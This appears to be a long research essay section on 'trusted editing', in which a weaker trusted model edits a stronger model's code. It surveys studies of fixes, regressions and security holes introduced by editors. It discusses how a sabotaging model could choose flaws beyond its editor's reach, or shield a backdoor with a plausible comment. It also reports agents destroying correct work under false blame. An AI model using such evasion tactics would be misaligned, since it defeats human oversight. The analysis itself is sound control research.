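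The patches scored 0.832 on average for functionality and 0.251 for security. The functionality score is the share of tests passed, and its median was 0.999. So although the table shows that over half the patches broke tests, a typical patch in the second row probably broke very few. The model preserved nearly everything the programs did, but most of the time it also left the vulnerability in place.

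The 33 patches that passed every test but left the attack open are the most worrying for trusted editing. A developer who ran only the ordinary tests would accept them, with some reason to feel reassured because a model had just worked on the security problem. Flaws in permissions, the rules for who may do what, led to this outcome in 35% of attempts.

Success varied widely with the type of flaw. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops, where a program never finishes, and 17% of flaws that let someone run a script in another user's browser. It fixed none of the input-checking flaws in 40 attempts, though those 40 patches still averaged 0.938 for functionality. So the type of flaw that models preserved most often in translation is also the one this model never repaired. Both results probably have the same cause. Whether a program should accept a particular input depends on what its owner wants,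 whereas an infinite loop is nearly always a mistake, and one can see from the code that it doesn't end.

Al-Maamari found no link between the model's success and the length or complexity of the code. But vulnerabilities that human programmers had fixed with larger patches tended to be harder for the model. This suggests that the model could handle the code well enough and had trouble deciding what to change.

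The model also didn't have to give up functionality to gain security, as only one patch in 319 blocked the attack but broke tests. This agrees with the argument from the refund function that a good fix changes the draft's behavior on only a small set of inputs, so preserving and fixing conflict only there. The hard part is finding those inputs, and knowing the type of flaw helps less than one might hope. Models did much better in *Fixed or Deleted?*, where an outside check identified the actual fault, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models and faults were different. An editor in trusted editing normally has neither the flaw type nor such a check.

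### Small changes in meaning

A faithful editor also has to judge whether its own changes affect what the code does. Software testing provides many examples for studying this. To find out how good their tests are, testers make small changes to a program, such as replacing `x == y` with `x != y`, and see whether any test fails. Each altered program is called a mutant, and a mutant that behaves the same as the original on every input is called equivalent. Estimates of the share of equivalent mutants range from 4 to 39%. No procedure can determine equivalence for every possible pair of programs, so anyone sorting mutants has to rely partly on judgement.

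Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested how well language models can tell the two kinds apart. They used ten models to turn code into numerical summaries, trained a classifier on the summaries from half of a collection of 4,390 pairs in Java and C, and tested it on the other half. The best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 81.88% for Java and 75.15% for C, compared with 50.80% and 10.08% for older compiler-based methods.

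These averages hide the direction of the mistakes, but one can work out the counts behind them from the published precision and recall. These are the results for two of the top-scoring models:

| | Real differences missed | Equivalent pairs judged different |
|---|---|---|
| Java (CodeT5+) | 0 of 1,401 | 121 of 249 |
| C (UniXCoder) | 40 of 91 | 33 of 453 |

The C classifier labeled 44% of real changes as harmless, while the Java classifier made no such errors. This is probably because each classifier learned to favor the more common answer in its examples. About 85% of the Java pairs really differed, while about 83% of the C pairs were equivalent.

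The C result is more relevant to an editor. If the strong model is good, most of its drafts are right, so an editor that has seen many of them has reason to treat the next one as correct. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes the editor more likely to miss an off-by-one error in a comparison.

An editor's task is also harder than the one in this experiment. The classifier saw both versions of the code and only had to decide whether they differed. An editor looking for the mistake in the refund function sees only `d < 30`, so it has to think of `d <= 30` itself and then decide which one the shop wants.

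The models in the table are small by current standards. CodeT5+ has 6 billion parameters and UniXCoder has 110 million. Shu and colleagues also gave the pairs and written instructions to models including a 2023 version of GPT-4, and found that this worked less well than training. A current model would very likely do better on the same pairs.

### Whether better models solve the problem

Most of the experiments above used models from 2024 and 2025. Models have since become better at finding vulnerabilities, so a developer choosing an editor today should expect lower failure rates than these experiments found.

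Even so, more recent evidence suggests that progress is uneven. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), models working alone repaired nearly every fault that was visible in the code, and struggled mainly when the code didn't reveal the rule it broke. If that holds for security flaws, newer editors should become very good at fixing the ones that are wrong in any program. They should improve more slowly at fixing the ones that depend on what the program is for, because they can make better guesses about unwritten rules but still have to guess.

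A better editor catches more of the mistakes in a fixed collection of code. In trusted editing, though, the drafts come from a strong model, and developers replace that model too. A newer strong model no longer makes many of the mistakes that the editor has just learned to catch.

How many of the strong model's mistakes the editor can recognise depends on how much their abilities overlap. As an invented example, suppose a task has 100 possible mistakes, of which the strong model avoids 90 and the editor can recognise 60. If the two models' abilities are unrelated, the editor will recognise about 6 of the 10 mistakes that remain. If the strong model already avoids every mistake the editor can recognise, the editor will recognise none of the 10. An improved editor that can recognise 80 would catch about 8 of the 10 in the first case, but it may still catch none in the second, because the strong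 model may already avoid all 20 of the mistakes the editor has learned to recognise.

Real pairs of models presumably fall between these cases. Even a very good programmer makes careless mistakes that a worse one can spot, and the refund mistake is one of these. Better editors should therefore help with careless mistakes, but they will help less with mistakes the strong model couldn't avoid because the task was hard. The editor's absolute skill matters even less against sabotage, because a strong model that wanted a flaw to survive would have good reason to choose one beyond its editor's ability to catch. The outcome then depends on the capability gap between the two models, which doesn't necessarily shrink when both improve.

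Skill at finding flaws doesn't always follow general ability, which is the most hopeful result for a weak editor. *SoK* tested six general models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.66. UniXCoder, the 110-million-parameter model from the mutant study, scored about 0.85 after training on examples of vulnerable code. A developer could train a small, trusted model the same way and run it alongside the editor.

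That 0.85 may not fully carry over to trusted editing, because the training examples came from the same collection as the test. A specialist model like this has learned what past vulnerabilities look like, and a strong model's remaining mistakes may look different.

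## How an editor breaks correct work by a stronger model

A weak editor can introduce errors into correct work because a correct passage it can't follow looks much like a mistake. It may delete the passage as an error or replace it with a method it understands better, and either change can break a working program. If it leaves the passage alone, it is trusting the strong model and may let a hidden flaw survive.

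### A line that looks useless

Suppose a laboratory wants a program that adds up a long list of sensor readings, and the strong model writes this:

```python
total = 0.0
lost = 0.0
for x in readings:
    y = x - lost
    t = total + y
    lost = (t - total) - y
    total = t
```

An editor that checks this with school algebra will conclude that `(t - total) - y` is always zero, because `t` equals `total + y`. In that case `lost` never changes, and the loop can be simplified to `total = total + x`. The editor makes that change, which shortens the program by more than half.

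But a computer stores numbers like these to only about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. In an extreme case, where the first reading is 10,000,000,000,000,000 and the next ten are 1 each, the short version rounds away every 1 and its total stays at 10,000,000,000,000,000. The draft saves the rounded-off amount in `lost`, adds it back at the next reading, and reaches the correct total of 10,000,000,000,000,010. Both versions would pass a test that used a few small whole numbers.

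A good current model would probably recognise this method, because textbooks describe it. Problems arise when the strong model uses a method it knows or has worked out but the editor doesn't know. The editor deletes `lost` out of the same habit that can lead it to delete a backdoor it never recognised.

### GPT-5.5 edits Claude's programs

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues gives the most direct measurement of this failure. Their 116 problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, and all were newer than the training data of both models. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 106 and Codex GPT-5.5 solved 83. Each model then edited its own drafts and the other's:

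| Writer | Editor | Right before | Right after | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |

The top row resembles trusted editing because a weaker model, GPT-5.5, edits drafts by a stronger one, Claude. In the row below, Claude edits the same drafts. Each editor fixed 3 of the 10 wrong programs, but GPT-5.5 did worse overall because it broke 13 working programs, while Claude broke 3.

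Xiang and colleagues point out that Claude's drafts start with a high score, which leaves an editor few errors to fix and many correct answers to break. Their design can't fully separate this effect from the effect of who edits whom. They also suspect that Claude checks its work more thoroughly before handing it over, since it took 86 seconds per problem and GPT-5.5 took 38. But when Claude edited its own drafts, it had just as little room for improvement and broke far fewer of them. This comparison is imperfect because Claude may simply have agreed with itself.

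When the stronger model edited the weaker model's programs, the result improved by 18 points, in line with earlier work by Olausson and colleagues on the strength of the repairing model. But the edited programs solved 104 problems, two fewer than Claude solved alone.

Suppose a developer trusted GPT-5.5 but not Claude. The developer wouldn't use Claude's raw drafts, so the fair comparison is with what GPT-5.5 can do by itself. Trusted editing of Claude's drafts produced 96 correct programs out of 116, compared with 83 when GPT-5.5 wrote them in one attempt. But GPT-5.5 produced 98 by editing its own drafts, which took 68 seconds per problem instead of 118 and cost 31 cents instead of 38. A difference of two programs is too small to mean much, but there is no sign here that GPT-5.5 did better by editing Claude's drafts than its own, even though Claude's were much better.

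### What the editors threw away

One of Claude's programs had to find the median, or middle value, of a window of the latest few numbers as it moved through a list. Claude kept the numbers in the window sorted, so the median was always in the middle. GPT-5.5 replaced this with heaps, which give quick access to the largest or smallest number in a group. A program can find the median by keeping the lower half of the numbers in one heap and the upper half in another. But it then has to keep the halves balanced and remove old numbers that may be buried inside a heap. The new version failed the hidden tests.

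Nobody recorded why GPT-5.5 made the change. Its instructions were to look for inefficiencies, and a sorted list can look slow to someone who expects a heap. But the draft was already fast enough to pass, and GPT-5.5 replaced a simple, working method with a harder one that it got wrong.

In another case, GPT-5.5 broke a program by deleting a single check. The program used a segment tree, which stores summaries of stretches of a list so that the program can quickly look up information about any stretch. The deleted line was a range guard, which checked the limits of the stretch and protected an unusual case. A guard like that has no effect on most inputs, so it is easy to mistake for unnecessary code.

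But GPT-5.5 had written that draft itself, so a capability gap can't explain the deletion. Claude similarly broke one of its own programs, which had passed, by changing how the code counted an optional digit. Models can damage delicate code even when they wrote it, and a skill gap adds to this existing problem.

Xiang and colleagues suggest from cases like these that GPT-5.5 tends to discard the draft's structure and start over when it is unsure, while Claude tends to keep the structure and repair one thing. They read only a handful of programs and didn't count rewrites, and there are exceptions. GPT-5.5 made a careful local repair to another of its own segment trees, and one of its three successful fixes to Claude's drafts replaced the whole method.

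GPT-5.5 broke 7.2% of its own correct drafts (6 drafts) and 12.3% of Claude's (13 drafts). With so few regressions, the difference could be chance. It could also be that an editor finds its own writing easier to follow, or that Claude's correct drafts are harder to edit because they include solutions to harder problems, which GPT-5.5 couldn't solve alone.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

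The study covers one pair of models on short, self-contained contest programs. The drop from 91.4% to 82.8% is barely statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.046). The direct comparison between the two mixed pairings, with 96 correct programs against 104, is not significant (adjusted p = 0.14). So there is fair evidence that GPT-5.5 made Claude's work worse, but not that either order of the two models gives better final programs.

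The editor couldn't run anything, and a test run would probably have exposed some of the 13 regressions. It also had no separate step for deciding whether to intervene, which Xiang and colleagues think may have encouraged rewriting.

Claude fixed one GPT-5.5 draft just by removing formatting marks around the code, which had stopped the testing software from reading it. At least one of GPT-5.5's failures was therefore not caused by a lack of programming skill, and the real gap between the models may be a little smaller than the 20-point difference in their scores.

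### The break-even point

Editing raises accuracy only if $(1-p)f > pr$, where $p$ is again the share of drafts that are right, $f$ the fix rate among wrong drafts and $r$ the regression rate among right ones. Adding $pf$ to both sides gives $f > p(f+r)$, and so

$$p < \frac{f}{f+r}$$

The right-hand side is a break-even point. If the strong model's accuracy is above it, editing lowers the quality of the work. When GPT-5.5 edited Claude's drafts, $f$ was 3/10 and $r$ was 13/106, which puts the break-even at about 0.71. Claude's accuracy was 0.914, far above it. These are the figures for all four pairings:

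| Writer | Editor | Fix rate $f$ | Regression rate $r$ | Break-even | Writer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 12.3% | 71.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 30.0% | 2.8% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 78.8% | 6.0% | 92.9% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 7.2% | 89.8% | 71.6% |

Claude produced only ten wrong drafts, so the true fix rate in the top row could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the regression rate stays the same, the break-even accuracy is between about 35% and 84%, all of which is below Claude's accuracy.

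An editor's break-even point depends on whose drafts it edits, because $f$ and $r$ both vary with the writer. GPT-5.5's was 71% on another model's drafts but almost 90% on its own, so it won't necessarily help every model that is right less than 71% of the time. A stronger writer leaves fewer easy mistakes to fix, so $f$ falls. Its correct solutions may also be harder to follow, which would raise $r$. A developer who upgrades the strong model and keeps the editor should therefore expect $p$ to rise while the break-even point falls.

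Both rates depend on how well the editor judges drafts and how well it writes replacements. Suppose the strong model is right 900 times in 1,000, and the editor changes 60% of the wrong drafts but only 10% of the right ones. That is fairly good judgement, but because most drafts are right, the editor changes 90 right drafts and 60 wrong ones. If half of the replacements in each group are right, the editor fixes 30 drafts and breaks 45. If 80% are right, it fixes 48 and breaks 18.

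An editor with imperfect judgement can still help if it writes good replacements, because most of its unnecessary changes then do no harm. This may be why Claude's edits improved GPT-5.5's drafts so much. A weak editor's unnecessary changes are more likely to do harm, because the drafts it misjudges are likely to be the ones it would have trouble writing itself.

### Machine translation had this problem earlier

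Machine translation researchers have spent years studying a similar arrangement, called automatic post-editing, in which one program translates a text and another corrects the translation. In *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation*, Chatterjee (2019) identifies over-correction as a problem in the field, because the editing program usually retranslates the whole draft.

His example also shows how hard this is to measure. The English sentence was "All values, even primitive values, are objects." The German draft read "alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte", which is close to the human-corrected version, and the editor changed it to "Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte". Chatterjee counts this as adding errors, but the editor's sentence is good German, while the draft wrongly runs two constructions together. The editor lost points because the human corrector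 had kept "handelt es sich um". Chatterjee notes that this scoring can penalise a correct alternative.

Larger tests found the pattern that the break-even formula would lead one to expect. Zhang and Wan (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Automatic Post-Editing*, sorted English-to-German drafts by quality and measured what an editor did to each group. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, in this case the human-corrected version. The table gives the change in score after editing:

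| Draft's score before editing | IT texts | Subtitles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | +22.85 | +50.10 | +8.53 |
| 21–40 | +17.49 | +46.05 | +5.02 |
| 41–60 | +14.37 | +32.01 | +1.15 |
| 61–80 | +7.25 | +18.34 | −2.11 |
| 81–100 | −1.00 | −3.52 | −5.03 |

The editor improved poor drafts and made the best ones worse in all three collections. The Wikipedia drafts came from the strongest translation system relative to the editor, and nearly half of them were in the top group. The editor lowered the average score of that collection.

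Some of the drop in the bottom row comes from the scoring. The best subtitle drafts averaged 99.21 before editing, so they had almost no room to improve, and any rewording, good or bad, would lower their score. So the errors that people found are more convincing. Zhang and Wan had students of German mark the problems in 100 of the Wikipedia translations before and after editing. Their categories add up to 30 problems corrected by the editor and 50 introduced. The editor corrected about half of the grammatical errors without adding any, but it mistranslated names in 18 sentences where the draft had not, and lost part of the meaning in 10. An editor like this makes the text more readable but less accurate. Human editors corrected 47 problems in the same drafts and introduced 26.

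By 2020, editors trained on fewer than 25,000 human corrections had barely improved the output of strong neural translation systems, and some researchers had suggested that the approach was finished. But Chollampatt, Tan and colleagues (2020) had more success in *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?*. They trained an editor on about 141,000 corrections to film and drama subtitles from a single translation system. The translation system itself beat Google Translate on such subtitles. Five professional translators rated the cases where the editor had changed more than punctuation or formatting. Their average accuracy rating was 3.4 out of 5 for the drafts, 3.9 for the edited versions and 4.3 for human corrections.

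With enough examples of one system's mistakes, then, an editor can improve that system's work on average, but it still doesn't learn to leave good drafts alone. In the subtitle column of the table above, which comes from the same collection and a similar editor, the best drafts still lost points. A developer copying this approach would need a very large number of reliable corrections to the strong model's drafts, from people or models able to correct them, and might need a new set after each upgrade.

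### Asking for a fix encourages the editor to find a fault

An editor's instructions can make it more likely to find fault with correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether it met its written requirement.

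The instructions came in three versions. One required only a yes or no, another also required a short explanation, and the longest required a verdict, followed by an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. More detailed instructions, especially those requiring explanations and corrections, led the models to reject more of the correct programs.

Jin and Chen suggest that asking a model to repair code pushes it towards excessive fault-finding, which matters for trusted editing because an editor's job is to make repairs. They also describe how a model without tests to rely on may invent a requirement that nobody stated, imagine a crash that can't happen, or object to code for breaking a stylistic rule. Their study measured verdicts rather than finished programs, so it shows why an editor might start changing a good draft but not how often the changes would break it.

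Newer models still have trouble standing by correct work, at least under pressure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 365 tasks. In each task, an AI agent's workspace contained correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session. A message or file then falsely attributed a later problem to that work. The agent had records supporting the work but couldn't access the facts needed to settle the matter, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. The worst performer, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged the work in 60% of runs.

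A false accusation is a stronger push than an ordinary request to edit, so that 60% doesn't measure how often editors break correct work. Of the models tested, the weaker ones tended to accept the blame and make the destructive change, while the stronger ones often found the evidence that the work was right and damaged it anyway. In one task, an agent recognised that deleting a certificate setting would cut off secure access to a website, but deleted it without having a replacement. So even an editor that understands a passage may change it if its instructions suggest that something must be wrong.

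Mao and colleagues also found that agents damaged work they had just finished more often than work that came with saved evidence. By analogy, a strong model could protect its unusual code by explaining it, and a comment about rounding would probably have saved `lost` in the example above. But the explanation comes from the model that the developer doesn't trust, so an editor that leaves alone any code with a plausible comment will also leave alone a backdoor that has one.

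### Damage during edits that someone asked for

Editors also lose and garble material even when someone has told them exactly what to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this in 19 models with DELEGATE-52, a test that uses documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

In each test, a model makes an edit and then reverses it. In one example, a model splits the accounts of a non-profit organisation into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it merges those files back into one in date order. A perfect editor would end with the original accounts, so any difference is damage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each field, so that a recipe's score doesn't fall if an ingredient moves up the list but falls a lot if 200 grams of butter becomes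 800.

The best-known result is that even the strongest models had damaged about a quarter of the content after 20 interactions, which is ten round trips. The scores after two interactions are closer to trusted editing, where the editor works on each draft once. The table gives those scores for eight of the models, along with the share of runs in which that one round trip cost the document at least 10 points out of 100:

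| Model | Score after two interactions | Runs losing 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 30.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 23.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 17.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 6.5% |

The two interactions are an edit and its reversal, so a single edit should do less damage than these scores suggest. If both steps do equal harm, one edit by GPT-5.4 preserves about 97% of a document and one by GPT-4o about 68%. The test can't show whether both steps do equal harm.

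The right-hand column shows how uneven the damage is, which can't be seen from the average. GPT-5.4 left most documents nearly intact and spoiled about one in seven. A developer who checked only a few edited documents could easily have missed the bad ones.

In a separate test of document length, GPT-5.4's score after two interactions fell from 97.3 for documents of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 90.1 for documents ten times as long. In the main test, giving it simple tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered its two-interaction score from 94.3 to 89.2, even though such tools might let it change one part of a file and leave the rest untouched.

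In both of Laban and colleagues' analyses, deletion made up a larger share of the damage from weaker models than from stronger ones. The first analysis counted the items in each document, such as the entries in an account book, before and after a round trip. It classed missing items as deletion and the rest of the damage as corruption, meaning content that was still there but wrong. Deletion made up 70 to 73% of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for the two Claude models. The second analysis labelled individual failures by type and found a much smaller difference, with deletion between 28 and 43% of failures for every model, so deletion was the weaker models' main failure only by the item count.

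Deleted entries are easier to catch than wrong amounts, because someone can compare the number of entries in the draft and the edited version, and a wrong amount leaves that number unchanged. A developer who moves to a better editor will therefore probably see less damage, with a larger share of it hard to notice.

Python code was the exception in DELEGATE-52. After all 20 interactions, 17 of the 19 models still preserved it almost perfectly, and it was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models scored 98 or higher. Yet GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working Python programs in a single pass, probably because its task was different. The DELEGATE-52 instructions specified the change to make, while GPT-5.5 had to decide for itself whether Claude's program was wrong. Models seem to be good at making a specified change to Python code without damaging it, but much less good at judging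 whether the code needs changing.

The reverse may hold for a report or a contract. Models in DELEGATE-52 did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured files, and worse on changes that reorganise a whole document than on local ones. An editor that rewrites all of a long report could damage it even if it judges every sentence correctly.

The documents in this test were real files from the internet, not drafts by a stronger model, so the scores measure how well a model edits documents in general, without the added difficulties of a capability gap. Scores rose from 45.6 for GPT-4o to 94.3 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, and models released since then have probably improved further. But a developer who trusts only weaker models may have to use one with a lower score.

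## Bugs and security holes that the editor adds

GPT-5.5 discarded a working method when it replaced Claude's sorted list with heaps. An editor can also keep a method and understand it, but get a detail wrong while rewriting it. The capability gap matters less for this kind of error, because copying a check correctly depends more on care than on ability, and even a very capable editor sometimes makes mistakes.

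### Four slips in one function

Suppose a wholesaler's website accepts orders for 1 to 500 of any item. The strong model writes this function to read the number that a customer types:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    n = int(text)
    if n < 1 or n > 500:
        raise ValueError("Order 1 to 500")
    return n
```

The editor gives the limit a name and tries to handle bad input more gently:

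```python
MAX_QUANTITY = 500

def read_quantity(text):
    try:
        quantity = float(text)
    except ValueError:
        return 0
    if quantity >= MAX_QUANTITY:
        raise ValueError("Order too large")
    return quantity
```

Both versions convert the text to a number, check it and return it, but they disagree on all of these inputs:

| Customer types | Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
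| 12 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 500 | 500 | Error |
| ten | Error | 0 |
| −3 | Error | −3.0 |

The order for 500 is a changed boundary case. The word "ten" shows a changed exception, which is a signal that interrupts the program until another part of it handles the problem. If the website relied on that signal to show the customer a message, it now processes an order for no items. The editor also changed the type of the result. Python treats 12.0 and 12 as equal, so a test that expects 12 still passes, but the program will crash if it later uses 12.0 to count out items in a loop.

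The last row shows lost validation. The editor kept the upper limit on quantity but dropped the lower one, so a customer can order −3 of an item. If the website multiplies quantity by price, ordering −3 items at £100 each takes £300 off the bill.

Researchers usually study slips like these in refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) sorted the reasons StarCoder2's refactorings failed their tests in ten Java projects. Unhandled edge cases accounted for 9% of failures and mishandled types for 8.7%. The larger groups were misunderstanding or inventing context (24.3%), wrong or inconsistent renaming (15.3%), and adding unrequested functions or variables (13.7%).

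Many of those failures were easy to notice. Simple repairs made without a language model, such as restoring a missing import or bracket, raised the share of passing refactorings from 68.4% to 80.3%. But the sample includes only errors that broke a test, so the breakdown leaves out any that the tests missed.

### Running both versions on thousands of inputs

Differential fuzzing can find bugs that an edit introduces unnoticed. It runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and looks for any difference. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) applied it to 364 Python programs from three standard collections. Six models rewrote each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, producing 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer instructed the models to return a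 program unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely.

The check has four steps:

1. Work out which inputs the program is meant to accept, including how they relate to each other. For example, one input might be a list and another a position within that list. GPT-4 had proposed these rules for an earlier project, and people had checked them.
2. Have a tool called a fuzzer generate inputs that obey the rules. Dristi and Dwyer used 2,000 for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program.
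3. Run the original and the refactoring on every input.
4. Compare the results. If even one pair differs, the refactoring has changed the program's behaviour.

The method compares the edited program's output with the original's, so nobody has to know the right answer for any input. It can therefore try thousands of inputs, where a person writing tests by hand might try ten. But it can't tell a regression from a fix, since both make the two versions differ, and it misses hidden flaws that the editor copies faithfully.

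Finding a difference proves that the two versions are not equivalent, but a fuzzer can miss a difference that exists. If it picked 2,000 quantities evenly at random between 1 and 500, it would have a 98% chance of trying 500 and catching the changed boundary in `read_quantity`. If the limit were a million, the chance would be 0.2%.

Dristi and Dwyer set aside 830 refactorings that timed out or didn't compile, leaving 3,538. The share that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The results also varied by collection:

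| Collection | Contents | Average tests per problem | Changed behaviour | Share of these that passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Functions | 7.7 | 22.1% | 20.7% |
| MBPP | Functions | 3.0 | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| APPS | Whole programs | 21.2 | 32.1% | 22.4% |

Models changed the behaviour of whole programs more often than that of single functions, presumably because a whole program has more details to get wrong. The existing tests missed about a fifth of these changes in each collection, even though APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests mostly repeat what the others cover. Of the 3,538 refactorings, 202 (about 6%) passed every test but behaved differently from the original.

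About 26% of refactorings changed the code's behaviour, whether the model was asked for simpler code or faster code. This is a problem for the case for editing, which relies on the editor rewriting things more plainly. GPT-4o was an exception. It broke fewer programs when asked for simpler code in all three collections, and on HumanEval it broke 8.5%, compared with 19.7% when asked for faster code.

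Dristi and Dwyer don't describe the differences, so some may have been trivial. But the method as they used it probably misses many security holes, because their fuzzer produced only inputs that the programs were meant to accept. Lost validation shows up only on inputs that a program should reject. If a rule limited quantities to the range 1 to 500, for example, the fuzzer would never have tried −3.

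### What newer models do

GPT-4o was the only closed model in that study and changed behaviour least often, though newer models have long since overtaken it. Even its results look better when judged by tests alone. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), GPT-4o's refactorings passed all their tests in all ten runs for about 80% of Python classes.

Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, used three newer models, which are plausible editors today because stronger models have since appeared. A scanning tool listed signs of poor design in 450 Java files from 15 open-source projects, such as code that was too complicated. Each model then rewrote every file to remove them, following a plan. The number of detected problems fell by 68 to 73%. The researchers also checked whether certain parts of each file had survived, and these are the shares of files that passed:

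| What had to survive | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception handling | 95.8% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Public methods, as other files call them | 93.3% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| Conditions, such as `if` statements | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Calls that report a failed check | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |

The failures in the bottom row probably come from the planning workflow or from the way the checking program counts. Three models with quite different editing habits each passed on exactly 257 files, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. On a subset of 150 files, the same models passed this check every time when they had a plain prompt and no planning workflow. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that current models delete such calls in four files out of ten.

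All of these checks are static, meaning a program inspects the code without running it, so they can't establish that an edit preserved the code's behaviour. The edited `read_quantity` has the same name and input as the draft, still contains a condition and still raises a `ValueError`, so it would pass a check for those features even though it lets customers order −3 items. A check that counts conditions may also report a loss when an editor merges two conditions into one without changing any result. The pass rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the models preserved behaviour. Waseem and colleagues say that their checks don't prove equivalence, and they ran no tests on the rewritten files.

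In a second study, *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five models, including the same three, produce 1,455 rewritten files. For 7.3% of them, another file in the project appeared to depend on a method that the rewritten file no longer contained. An editor is especially likely to make this mistake if it sees only one file at a time. A static check for signs of changed behaviour raised a warning for 19.9% of the files.

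Tests gave a clear result for only 65 of the rewritten files: 60 passed and 5 failed. With so few files, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3 to 17%. The tests also cast doubt on the static warnings. The study's screening rules labelled 93.8% of all the files as high risk, including 50 of the 60 that passed.

In another recent study, *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 pieces of Java code for readability, five times each. They describe functional breaks as "rare but non-zero with each iteration". Newer models therefore probably change the code's behaviour less often than the 19 to 35% that Dristi and Dwyer measured. It is hard to say how much less often, because these studies relied on tests or static checks, and tests missed a fifth of the changes in the fuzzing study.

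### Ten rounds of improvement

A mistake like the one in `read_quantity` matters more in code that protects something valuable. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java samples that do security-critical jobs, such as storing passwords and building database queries. Scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in any of them. GPT-4o revised each sample ten times, working from its own previous version, without human intervention between rounds. The researchers did this with each of four kinds of prompt and checked all 400 versions for vulnerabilities with scanning tools and manual review.

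They found 387 distinct vulnerabilities in code that had started with none:

| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Speed or lower memory use | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The average number per sample was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. (The abstract also reports a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Code with no vulnerabilities can't have a percentage rise, so the comparison must be with some later round, and the paper doesn't identify it.)

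Prompts that asked for better security produced far fewer vulnerabilities than the other prompts, and 27% of the rounds that used them made the code more secure. Most of these gains came in the first three rounds, when GPT-4o added obvious protections such as input checks. The new flaws often came from excessive efforts to improve security. GPT-4o replaced standard encryption tools with its own versions, added layers of protection that didn't fit together, or used methods that experts no longer consider safe.

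Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 pieces of Python and Java code. With GPT-4o, a scanning tool found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the ten-round series. With GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the same tool found an increase in only 4.2 to 10.5%, but this range covers only the more serious vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show that these models were that much safer. Claude Opus 4.5 also read the code and found more reliability problems at the end than at the start in 42.5 to 52.5% of the series.

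Scanning tools miss some removed safeguards because they look for known patterns of bad code, and deleting a check may leave no such pattern. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked for simpler code and the model removed a function called `validate_user_input`. The remaining code was a standard, safe-looking database query, and two scanning tools reported nothing new. In another example, a user asked for better performance and the model emptied the code that handled exceptions, so errors went unreported.

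Revision has also been found to improve security. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five coding models reviewed and revised programs over three rounds. The share of secure programs rose by 6 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. One model, QwenCoder, went from about 73% secure to just over 80% in the first round and made fewer than 1% of cases worse.

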